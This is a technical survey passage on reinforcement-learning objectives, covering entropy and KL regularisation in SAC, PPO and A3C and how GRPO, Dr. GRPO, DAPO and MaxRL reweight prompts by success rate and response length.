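The results for general policies do not rely on tables, but they require smoothness. Nota assumes that the score has a fixed upper limit, and remarks in a footnote that standard neural networks rarely satisfy this condition. Wang and colleagues make the weaker assumption that the derivatives of the action probabilities themselves are limited, but they also assume a limit on how quickly the gradient of the return can change. In a deep network, all of these quantities can grow with the size of the weights. One can assume that the weights stay within some region during training, but the constants then depend on that region, which nobody has measured.

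Su and colleagues add conditions on the critic, which must be able to represent the true value function exactly and have a training loss with a favourable shape near the solution. Every relevant action must also keep a probability of at least $p_{\min}$, and one term of their bound contains $1/p_{\min}^2$ unless a smaller limit on the probability ratios is available. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives at least one of them a probability of 0.00001 or less, which makes that factor at least $10^{10}$. The analysis also excludes the common practice of rescaling advantages within a batch, and Su and colleagues state that their guarantees do not cover unrestricted neural PPO.

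Each proof also covers only some of the departures. Nota and Wang and colleagues study the missing factor $\gamma^t$ for updates on fresh data, while Su and colleagues study reused data and clipping but keep the factor in their update. The usual implementation of PPO with $\gamma < 1$ reuses data, clips, and omits the factor.

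## The view that they optimise a different objective: entropy and KL terms

Designers often depart from the stated objective deliberately by adding an entropy term, which rewards the policy for staying random, or a KL term, which penalises it for moving away from a reference policy. The update then no longer follows the gradient of the expected return, but it may follow the gradient of the return plus the added term. If so, the algorithm optimises a different objective, and a short formula gives its optimal policy. Whether ordinary code optimises this objective depends on where it puts the extra term.

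### The maximum-entropy objective

The entropy of a policy in state $s$ is

$$H(\pi(\cdot\mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s).$$

It is zero if the policy always takes the same action and $\log n$ if it chooses uniformly among $n$ actions. The maximum-entropy objective adds it to every reward:

$$J_{\text{ent}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\big(r_t + \tau H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big)\Big].$$

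The coefficient $\tau$ is called the temperature. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, credit the objective to Brian Ziebart's 2010 doctoral thesis. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, built a deep-learning algorithm on this objective, usually called SAC. They describe its aim as succeeding at the task while acting as randomly as possible. SAC became a standard method for controlling simulated robots.

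To find the best policy, take a single decision in which action $a$ is worth $q(a)$, and define

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{e^{q(a)/\tau}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_b e^{q(b)/\tau}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $q(a) = \tau\log\pi^*(a) + \tau\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective gives, for any policy $\pi$,

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,q(a) + \tau H(\pi) = \tau\log Z - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same. So $\pi^*$, the softmax of the action values, is the only optimum, and its value is $\tau\log Z$. In a longer task, we compute the values backwards from the end. The value of a state is $V(s) = \tau\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the next reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected $V$ of the next state. These "soft" values therefore include the entropy the agent will collect later.

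### Entropy in the reward and entropy in the loss

SAC puts entropy in the reward. Its critic learns the soft values, and its policy update moves the policy towards their softmax. PPO and the older policy-gradient algorithm A3C instead compute advantages from the ordinary rewards and add $\tau\nabla H(\pi(\cdot\mid s))$ to the update at each state in the batch. This entropy bonus makes the policy more random in the states it visits, but it doesn't credit an action for leading to states where the policy will be random. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (Schulman, Chen and Abbeel, 2017) calls this kind of update "naive" and the version with entropy in the returns "proper".

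A small example shows the difference between adding an entropy bonus to the loss and adding entropy to the reward. The agent first chooses between A and B. A gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. B gives a reward of 0.9 and leads to a second choice among three actions, all with zero reward. There is no discounting, and $\tau = 0.1$. With the bonus in the loss, the first choice settles at the softmax of the ordinary values 1 and 0.9, which favours A. With entropy in the reward, the second choice adds $0.1\log 3$, or about 0.11, to the value of B, raising it above that of A.

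| What the algorithm maximises | Value of A | Value of B | Probability of A | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return alone | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Return, with an entropy bonus in the loss | 1 | 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.973 |
| Maximum-entropy objective | 1 | 1.01 | 0.475 | 0.948 |

The three later actions add nothing to the agent's score, but they make B the more likely choice. The same happens at any temperature above $0.1/\log 3$, or about 0.091.

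In this example the loss bonus leads to a stable policy, but its update is not the gradient of any fixed function. The agent reaches the second choice only by taking B, so the size of the bonus there depends on the parameters of the first choice, but the update to the first choice does not depend on how random the second one is. In a true gradient these two dependencies would have to match, because the order of partial derivatives does not matter.

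Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017), in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, raise the related concern that A3C may fail to reach any stationary point. Each of its updates follows the gradient of a function that weights states by how often the current policy visits them, so the function changes from one update to the next. They believe that A3C does not converge, but do not prove it. The problem disappears if the entropy is part of the objective, which is then a concave function of how often the agent takes each action in each state. It therefore has no inferior local optima as a function of those frequencies, although it can still have them as a function of a network's weights. *Combining policy gradient and Q-learning* (2016) had studied the fixed points of such updates and found that, for a small entropy bonus, the action values implied by the policy nearly satisfy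 the Bellman equation. Neu and colleagues point out that this does not show that training reaches a fixed point.

The "different objective" view describes SAC's formula well, but PPO's entropy bonus only loosely. In practice, the distinction has often mattered little. Schulman and colleagues compared the two versions on Atari games, with $\tau = 0.01$, 320 million frames and three random seeds. The proper version did as well as the naive one or possibly better, even though they had tuned the settings for the naive one. Neu and colleagues likewise found little difference on a small grid task between A3C's shifting objective and their consistent one when they reduced the entropy term over time in both.

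### The KL penalty and its optimum

Reinforcement learning on a language model usually starts from a model that already writes fluent text, and designers want to keep most of its behaviour. Many of them therefore add a KL penalty. For a given prompt, let $R(y)$ be the reward for response $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference policy (usually the model before this training) and $\beta$ the coefficient of the penalty. The objective is

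$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The derivation follows the same steps as before. Define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,e^{R(y')/\beta}.$$

Then $R(y) = \beta\log\big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big) + \beta\log Z$, and the objective equals $\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The optimum is again $\pi^*$.

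Suppose the reference model solves a problem with probability 0.01, and a correct response receives a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The formula multiplies the odds of a correct response by $e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.1$ this factor is about 22,000, and the probability rises to about 0.995. At $\beta = 0.5$ the factor is 7.4, and the probability rises to 0.07. Solving the problem every time would require a divergence of at least $\log 100$, or about 4.6. The penalty for that divergence is 0.46 at $\beta = 0.1$, but 2.3 at $\beta = 0.5$, which exceeds the reward of 1. A moderate-looking coefficient can therefore stop a model from learning problems that it rarely solves, even with perfect optimisation.

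Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, $e^{R(y)/\beta}$ acts as the likelihood, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. Training is then variational inference, which fits a distribution to the posterior by minimising a KL divergence. They argue that plain reward maximisation is the wrong goal for a language model because, if one response has the highest reward, the best policy gives that response every time, however good the reward function is. The penalty prevents this collapse. Under $\pi^*$, responses with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model. Korbak and colleagues also point to a method that minimises the divergence in the other direction, which is not equivalent to reinforcement learning but gets comparable results. They conclude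 that the usual recipe succeeds because it matches a target distribution, not because it maximises reward.

The algebra is standard, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for whole sequences of states. The proof requires a policy that can produce any distribution over sequences. A model writing text by itself can do so in principle, but an agent in a random environment cannot control the outcomes of chance events, so it may be unable to match the posterior.

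The Bayesian interpretation is more open to question, because it does not determine $\beta$. Halving $\beta$ squares the likelihood, as if the same evidence had arrived twice, and the reward does not determine how many times to count it. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on such settings. The interpretation also does not explain why, in published experiments, reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence as training proceeds.

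The formula also describes only the end of training. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the policy reaches a given divergence. In the experiments it discusses, policies trained with the penalty scored higher on the proxy reward used in training than early-stopped policies at the same divergence, but no higher on the true reward. A run that stops early need not be near $\pi^*$ for any $\beta$. Even a long run approaches $\pi^*$ only if the code computes the penalty's gradient correctly.

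### Robustness and smoother optimisation

The existence of an optimum does not explain why anyone should want it. One defence of entropy is that it prepares the agent for conditions it did not meet in training. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved that the maximum-entropy objective is equivalent to a worst-case objective. Consider a single decision among $n$ actions at temperature 1. An adversary may replace the rewards $r(a)$ with any $\tilde r(a)$ for which $\log\sum_a e^{r(a)-\tilde r(a)} \le \epsilon$. The lowest expected reward that it can impose on a policy is

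$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] + H(\pi) - \epsilon.$$

With $\epsilon = \log n$, the adversary can cut one action's reward by almost $\log n$ if it raises the others enough. An agent that always takes the same action can lose that much, while a uniformly random agent loses nothing. Maximising reward plus entropy is therefore the same as maximising the worst-case reward over the reward functions the adversary can choose.

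Other experiments tested robustness to physical changes. In one, a simulated robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and a search procedure looked for the most damaging shift in the hole's position. Standard and maximum-entropy training both succeeded almost every time for small shifts, but at 1.5 and 2 centimetres only the maximum-entropy policy still worked. It had learned many routes to the hole, while the standard policy always took the same one.

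The theory behind this second kind of robustness requires that, to do well on a reward under changed dynamics, the agent train on a different, pessimistic reward, built from the logarithm of the original and a term for the randomness of the environment. Eysenbach and Levine state that the method is not robust with respect to the reward it trains on, and that robustness requires a fairly large entropy coefficient. An earlier paper, *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019), showed that every robust-reward problem has a maximum-entropy counterpart with the same solution. But the counterpart's reward is the logarithm of the robust policy, so one has to solve the robust problem first.

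Robust behaviour may not require entropy in the reward. Yu and colleagues trained SAC on a navigation task modelled on one of Eysenbach and Levine's, and compared it with a variant that keeps entropy in the policy loss but removes it from the critic. When they added an obstacle after training, the variant scored 9.68 on average and ordinary SAC scored 9.46. This is only one task, but it suggests that a random policy can be robust whether or not its critic includes entropy.

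Another defence is that entropy makes the original problem easier to solve. Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (*Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, 2018) trained an agent on a grid of 25 squares with a good reward in one corner and a poorer one in another. They computed the gradient exactly, so sampling noise could not cause failures. About a quarter of random starting points still led to the poorer corner. When they added an entropy term and reduced it during training, none of them did. The entropy term removed the flat region around the poorer solution, and a more random policy opened a path of steady improvement from that solution to the better one.

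Ahmed and colleagues varied the randomness of the policy directly in simulated walking tasks. On Hopper and Walker, two standard tasks with legged robots, more random policies could be trained with learning rates up to ten times higher and reached final rewards two to eight times higher. On HalfCheetah, a similar task, final rewards were about the same at every level of randomness. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the effect depends heavily on the environment.

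These two defences support different claims. If the aim is robustness, the designer wants to optimise the entropy-augmented objective, but if it is smoother optimisation, the designer still wants to optimise the original return and uses the entropy term as a temporary aid.

### Tasks where the entropy reward does harm

An entropy reward can change whether an agent gains by prolonging an episode. Yu and colleagues built a chain of five positions in which the agent loses 0.05 per step until it reaches the end. The action is a number between $-1$ and 1, and only values of at least 0.8 move the agent towards the end. A uniformly random policy has an entropy of $\log 2$, about 0.7, so at a temperature of 0.2 it earns an entropy reward of 0.14 per step until the episode ends. This outweighs the penalty, so the agent does better by never finishing, and SAC with this fixed temperature made hardly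 any progress. On a walking task, SAC trained a two-legged robot to do the splits and stay on the ground, which kept the episode going without any forward movement.

Part of this effect comes from a constant. With $n$ actions, entropy equals $\log n$ minus the KL divergence from the uniform policy, so an entropy bonus differs from a KL penalty only by $\tau\log n$ per step. This difference adds up over a longer episode. In the example with A and B, using the KL penalty in the reward would return B's value to 0.9 and A's probability to 0.73. Schulman and colleagues found that the constant made a large difference on Atari, where the entropy bonus did better than the KL penalty. They suggest that its advantage may have come simply from a small extra reward per step.

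Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, make a more general objection. Difficult control tasks often include states where only a narrow range of actions works, so a successful policy must have low entropy there. In a state where every action fails equally, the agent can act as randomly as it likes. In their simplest example, half of the first actions lead to a good state and half to a bad one. In the good state, a tenth of the possible actions earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn $-20$. In the bad state, every action earns $-1$. At a temperature of 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the soft value of moving to the good state is $-0.603$ and that of moving to the bad one is $-0.304$. As expected, SAC learned to choose the bad state, and PPO without an entropy bonus learned to choose the good one.

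They also proved that any task with continuous actions can be modified to produce this failure at any state. Adding intermediate states can leave the truly optimal policy unchanged while making the maximum-entropy policy at that state anything one likes, including the worst possible. More data or better exploration would not fix this, because the failure is in the optimum itself. However, the proof relies on choosing the modification after fixing the temperature. In the simple example, the exact maximum-entropy policy favours the good state at any temperature below about 0.87. The theorem therefore does not show how often ordinary tasks have this structure at ordinary settings.

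Zhang and colleagues compared SAC at a temperature of 0.2 with PPO on six control tasks, using five random seeds. PPO did better at steering a fast vehicle, flying a four-rotor drone and controlling a four-legged robot. SAC did better on Hopper, on balancing a two-link arm and on getting round a wall, where PPO got stuck. SAC could fly the drone when the researchers simplified its physics, but not under the realistic model.

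SAC and PPO differ in many ways besides entropy, so this comparison alone proves little. A better-controlled test trained a second critic on the same data as SAC's own, but without the entropy term. At critical moments, the second critic gave the highest values to actions that would have saved the vehicle or drone, while SAC's own critic gave higher values to actions that led to failure. A modified version of SAC then used the second critic wherever the two critics' values differed greatly.

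| Average return (± standard deviation) | Vehicle | Drone | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, temperature 0.2 | −2004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3484 ± 324 |
| SAC, automatic temperature | −1552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2572 ± 901 |
| SAC with the second critic | −1250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3285 ± 958 |

The improvement on the drone is clear, but the vehicle results overlap considerably. The modified algorithm still has an entropy term in its policy loss, so in the states where it switches critics, it in effect drops entropy from the reward and keeps it in the loss. Yu and colleagues had tested this change three years earlier. Across 26 control tasks, they found that entropy in the loss alone generally did as well as entropy in both places, and sometimes much better. On four standard locomotion tasks, the two performed about equally.

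These results weaken the case that the maximum-entropy objective explains SAC's success. Without entropy in the critic, the algorithm no longer optimises that objective, yet performance rarely suffers. Some algorithms may need no entropy term at all. On Atari games, *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) found that several alternative policy objectives still performed well with no entropy term in either the policy update or the critic, though discrete SAC did not.

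### Annealing the coefficient

Defenders can reply that the temperature need not stay fixed. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) notes that the original objective returns as the temperature goes to zero. With $n$ discrete actions, it is easy to bound what entropy costs on the way. The maximum-entropy policy scores at least as well as the best ordinary policy on return plus entropy, so it can fall short on return by at most $\tau$ times its own total entropy, or

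$$\frac{\tau\log n}{1-\gamma}.$$

With four actions and $\gamma = 0.99$, this is 13.9 at $\tau = 0.1$ and 1.39 at $\tau = 0.01$. In the example with A and B, lowering the temperature from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the probability of A from 0.475 to 0.9999.

Some proofs also show that training can follow the optimum as it shifts with a shrinking entropy term. Neu and colleagues argue that their consistent version of the entropy objective converges to the ordinary optimal policy as the entropy term fades. Sethi, Šiška and Zhang (2024), in *Entropy annealing for policy mirror descent in continuous time and space*, analysed an idealised algorithm that updates continuously with exact gradients. At a fixed temperature, it converges to the optimum of the entropy-regularised problem exponentially fast. If the temperature falls at a suitable rate, it converges to the ordinary optimum instead, with an error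 of order $1/S$ after running time $S$ for discrete actions, and $1/\sqrt{S}$ for general actions under further conditions. *Randomized Optimal Switching Problem and Related Mirror Descent Flow* (2026) extends the approach to deciding when to switch between modes of operation, and lists robustness to noisy estimates as an open challenge.

Deep networks learn from noisy estimates and can get stuck. SAC usually tunes the temperature automatically until the policy's average entropy matches a target, and the temperature typically starts high and falls. Yu and colleagues observed that the robot doing the splits took a long time to recover even after its entropy reward had become very small. Starting with a lower temperature reduced such problems on some tasks but hurt exploration on others. Zhang and colleagues found that automatic tuning improved SAC on some of their difficult tasks, but never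 enough to outperform PPO.

A designer who uses a KL penalty may not want its coefficient to reach zero. As $\beta$ shrinks, $\pi^*$ puts nearly all its probability on the highest-reward responses but keeps them in the reference model's proportions. At $\beta = 0$, every mixture of those responses is equally good, including always giving the same one, so the objective no longer preserves variety.

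## The view that they optimise a different objective: dividing by the spread of rewards

An algorithm can change its objective without adding a term to it. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 and DeepSeek later used to train its reasoning model R1, divides each advantage by the standard deviation of a group of rewards. When rewards are either 0 or 1, one can calculate what GRPO maximises, and the division changes it. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless presents REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO as all maximising the same expected reward.

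### GRPO's update

For each prompt $x$, the model samples a group of $G$ responses, often 8 or 16, and a checker gives each response $y_i$ a reward $R_i$. Every token in the response then has the same advantage,

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G) + c},$$

where the small constant $c$ prevents division by zero. The group mean replaces the critic, which saves the cost of training a second large network. GRPO then maximises the surrogate

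$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^G \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\big).$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in the response, $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability ratio for token $t$, and the clip function limits that ratio to the range between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. Many versions also subtract a KL penalty. On the first step after sampling, every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. Leaving out the penalty and, for now, the division by length, the update for one prompt is

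$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^G \hat A_i\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x).$$

If two of eight responses are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one $-0.58$. Without the division, these would be 0.75 and $-0.25$. If only one is correct, the division has a larger effect and raises that response's advantage from 0.875 to 2.65. If all eight responses have the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing.

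### From weights to objectives

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, showed that with binary rewards, updates of this kind increase some function of the success rate. Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers a given prompt correctly. Take one response, and suppose that $s$ of the other $G-1$ are correct. The algorithm multiplies the response's score by some weight, $b_s$ if the response is correct and $a_s$ if it is wrong. Summing $\pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ over all correct responses gives $\nabla p$, and summing it over all wrong ones gives $-\nabla p$. The expected contribution is therefore $(b_s-a_s)\nabla p$, and averaging over $s$ gives an expected update of

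$$\kappa(p)\,\nabla p, \qquad \kappa(p)=\sum_{s=0}^{G-1}(b_s-a_s)\binom{G-1}{s}p^s(1-p)^{G-1-s}.$$

Since $\kappa$ depends only on $p$, it is the derivative of some function $h(p)$, which is increasing as long as correct responses have higher weights than wrong ones. The expected update over a set of prompts is the gradient of the average of $h(p)$. With three or more reward levels, the expected update may not be the gradient of any function.

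Plain REINFORCE gives correct responses a weight of 1 and wrong ones a weight of 0, so $\kappa=1$ and $h(p)=p$, the ordinary success rate. Subtracting the average reward of the other responses lowers both weights equally and leaves $\kappa$ unchanged. Subtracting the mean of the whole group only multiplies $\kappa$ by $1-1/G$.

Rejection sampling keeps the correct responses and averages their scores. A correct response then has a weight of $G/(s+1)$ and a wrong one has none, so

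$$\kappa(p)=\frac{1-(1-p)^G}{p}.$$

This is close to $1/p$, the derivative of $\log p$, unless $p$ is so small that most groups contain no correct response. Davis and Recht point out that an algorithm can follow the gradient of $\log p$ exactly if it keeps sampling until it has a fixed number of correct responses.

For GRPO, take a very large group and set $c=0$. The group's mean and standard deviation approach $p$ and $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and

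$$\kappa(p)=\frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}+\frac{p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

GRPO weights a prompt with success rate $p$ by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, so it maximises the average of that function over prompts. The weight is 7.1 at $p=0.02$ and 2 at $p=0.5$, so a small improvement on the harder prompt counts about 3.6 times as much. Raising its success rate from 2 to 3 per cent increases this average as much as raising the easier prompt's from 50 to about 53 per cent. GRPO gives a prompt that the model already solves 98 per cent of the time the same weight as one it solves 2 per cent of the time, whereas maximising the average of $\log p$ would give it only about half the weight of a prompt at 50 per cent.

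The reweighting is weaker with smaller groups. The table shows the weight given to an improvement at $p=0.02$ divided by the weight given to the same improvement at $p=0.5$, with $c=0$.

| Algorithm | $G=8$ | $G=16$ | $G=64$ | Limit | $h(p)$ in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | $p$ |
| GRPO | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 3.6 | $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ |
| Rejection sampling | 3.7 | 6.9 | 18 | 25 | $\log p$ |

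A larger constant in the denominator also weakens this effect. For large groups, GRPO's $\kappa$ becomes $1/(\sqrt{p(1-p)}+c)$, so the factor of 3.6 falls to 2.5 at $c=0.1$ and to 1.3 at $c=1$. As $c$ grows, $h$ approaches a multiple of $p$.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives an identity that helps to explain the effect of group size. If $k$ of the $G$ responses are correct, the standard deviation of the rewards is $\sigma=\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. GRPO's update for the group is then $\sigma$ times the difference between the average score of the correct responses and that of the wrong ones. Without the division, it is $\sigma^2$ times the same difference. When the probability of a correct response is $p=0.02$, the true standard deviation is 0.14, but a group of eight that contains both correct and wrong responses has a standard deviation of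 at least 0.33, so dividing by it amplifies the update much less than dividing by the true value would. The identity also shows that, for the same difference in scores, GRPO still makes its largest updates when a group is evenly split. The division therefore reduces but does not remove the disadvantage of prompts that the model almost always fails or almost always solves.

Bay and Yearick estimated the size of the shift from Llama-3.1-8B's success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems, modelling each problem with its own single parameter. In the large-group limit, problems with success rates below 10 or above 90 per cent account for 13.9 per cent of the total update without the division and 24.7 per cent with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, their share rose only from 14.3 to 17.0 per cent.

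At that group size, every response would get the same reward in 44 per cent of the problems' groups, and those groups would contribute nothing to the update. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, discards such groups and samples more. If the replacements come from other prompts, the expected update gets larger but keeps its direction. Resampling the same prompt until its responses get different rewards would change $h$ considerably. With groups of eight, an improvement at $p=0.02$ would then count about nine times as much as one at $p=0.5$.

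### When the choice of function matters

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to $p$ itself. If a model is flexible enough to solve every prompt, every increasing $h$ reaches its maximum when all success rates are 1. They call the choice of $h$ superfluous in that case, and compare arguments about GRPO and REINFORCE to arguments about which loss function is best for classification. They allow that $h$ can affect the course of training and that the best choice depends on the task.

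The functions no longer agree if a model has to give up success on one prompt to gain it on another. Suppose that a single parameter $u$ between 0 and 1 controls two success rates,

$$p_1 = 0.6-0.2u, \qquad p_2 = 0.05+0.15u.$$

Raising $u$ lowers the success rate on the easier prompt more than it raises the rate on the harder one, so the mean success rate is highest at $u=0$. The derivative of the arcsine objective is proportional to $0.15/\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}-0.2/\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}$, which is zero at $u=7/9$.

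| What the algorithm maximises | Best $u$ | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | Mean success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.325 |
| GRPO's $h$, groups of 8 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.325 |
| GRPO's $h$, groups of 16 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.309 |
| $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.306 |
| $\log p$ | 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.300 |

Maximising the arcsine or logarithmic objective lowers average success but solves the harder prompt more often. Some designers may want that trade-off, but maximising expected reward doesn't produce it. In this example, GRPO's reweighting is too weak to change the best policy with groups of eight, but it changes the policy substantially with groups of 16. Raising the group size to reduce noise may therefore also change the objective.

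Ge and Liang (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend the division as an adaptive step size that accounts for how sharply the objective curves for each prompt. In their experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, dividing by each prompt's own standard deviation worked better than dividing by one value for the whole batch or not dividing at all. The gains appeared in the middle of training, when the spread of rewards differed most between prompts. At 7 billion parameters, the three versions were statistically indistinguishable.

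This account is compatible with the arcsine objective. If each prompt had its own parameters, a different step size for each would affect only the speed of learning. When prompts share a parameter, as with $u$ above, the step sizes also determine the value at which the prompts' opposing updates cancel.

### Response length and Dr. GRPO

The arcsine result leaves out GRPO's division by the response length $|y_i|$. With that division, the expected update depends on response lengths as well as on $p$, so Davis and Recht's argument no longer applies.

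In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) called both divisions biases. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to very easy and very hard prompts. Dividing by length gives each token less weight in a longer response. If two wrong responses have the same advantage but one has 100 tokens and the other 1000, each token of the longer response receives a tenth of the penalty. Training therefore discourages long wrong responses less than short ones, and favours short correct responses over long ones. Liu and colleagues removed both divisions, using a constant in place of the length, and named the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". Apart from clipping, it is REINFORCE with a baseline, so its $h$ is a multiple of $p$.

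They compared the two algorithms by training the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model, on problems from the MATH dataset. Responses grew longer under both as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward gains had slowed, while under Dr. GRPO they levelled off. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong responses were much shorter, with no loss in reasoning performance. A comparison on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same excess growth under GRPO. Many researchers had taken longer responses as a sign that a model was learning to reflect on its work. These results suggest that part of the growth came from the formula. The experiments removed both divisions together, so they do not isolate the effect of either one.

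Liu and colleagues also used Dr. GRPO to train the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 43.3 per cent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, after 27 hours of training on eight A100 GPUs. Before this training, the model scored 16.7 per cent with the same prompt format. This shows that training works well without the two divisions, but it does not show that removing them raised the score.

The length division also occurs outside GRPO. Liu and colleagues examined five popular open-source implementations of PPO for language models and found it in all of them, although PPO's formula does not contain it. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and the division is harmless.

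Later papers disagree about whether GRPO makes responses longer overall. *Cliff* (2026) treats a finished response of $n$ tokens as $n-1$ decisions to continue and one decision to stop. Because the advantages in a group sum to zero, the paper concludes that GRPO encourages longer responses only if correct responses are already longer than wrong ones. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that wrong responses were longer when GRPO trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, so by *Cliff*'s rule GRPO should make that model's responses shorter. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026), which applies GRPO to images, also derives a bias towards short outputs and uses Dr. GRPO to remove it. These findings are compatible with Liu and colleagues' mechanism, which favours short responses among the correct ones and long responses among the wrong ones, so that the net effect depends on how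 many of each the model produces.

DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token has the same weight and long responses have more influence than short ones. *EviRover* (2026), a paper on agents that inspect images, objects that this gives too much weight to long attempts, including those that are long only because of failed or redundant actions.

In general, no update can both follow the true gradient and be neutral towards length. The true gradient gives every token its response's full advantage, so a response of 1000 tokens contributes ten times as many terms as one of 100. Giving the two responses equal total weight requires shrinking the longer one's terms, which makes the update depart from the gradient. Ding and colleagues (2026) studied which classes of policy allow an update to be both a correct gradient and neutral towards length. Schwab (2026) notes in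 *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates* that a biased update may still be an ascent direction, although in one exact example the update lowers the success rate.

### Choosing the logarithm on purpose

If the choice of $h$ can affect the result, a designer might choose it deliberately. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for $\log p$, because supervised learning normally maximises the logarithm of the probability of the right answer. The paper's algorithm, MaxRL, starts from the expansion

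$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k},$$

in which $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that $k$ attempts all fail. Keeping only the first term leaves $p-1$, which has the same gradient as the success rate. Keeping the first $T$ terms gives an objective with the derivative $(1-(1-p)^T)/p$, the same weight as in rejection sampling with groups of $T$. A larger group therefore brings MaxRL closer to $\log p$, whereas in REINFORCE it only reduces noise. In code, the change from GRPO is one line: MaxRL divides by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. (This version subtracts a baseline and skips groups without a correct response, which makes $T$ equal to $G-1$.)

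The first test used image classification, where exact maximum-likelihood training is possible. With enough samples per image, MaxRL closely matched exact training, while REINFORCE made little progress from its low initial success rate. In a second test, a small transformer learned to navigate a million different mazes. MaxRL with 4 attempts per maze beat RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 beat GRPO with 128. RLOO is a version of REINFORCE that uses the average reward of the other attempts as its baseline.

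The third comparison used two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on about 50,000 mathematics problems with 16 responses each. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or exceeded GRPO's success rate on a single attempt. In seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, it also gave a higher chance of at least one correct answer in many attempts than either GRPO or the original model.

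Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, found much smaller differences. Hou trained a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, which consists of grade-school word problems, using groups of eight, 80 steps and two random seeds. The variants included GRPO with a constant length divisor, Dr. GRPO, a form of rejection sampling and MaxRL's division by the mean. Their average accuracies ranged from 49.7 to 53.7 per cent, and two runs of the same variant differed by up to 1.8 points. Dr. GRPO was slightly ahead of standard GRPO with both seeds. Hou regards the differences between variants as seed noise. Some may be real, since the range of averages is about twice the largest gap between seeds, but two seeds are too few to tell.

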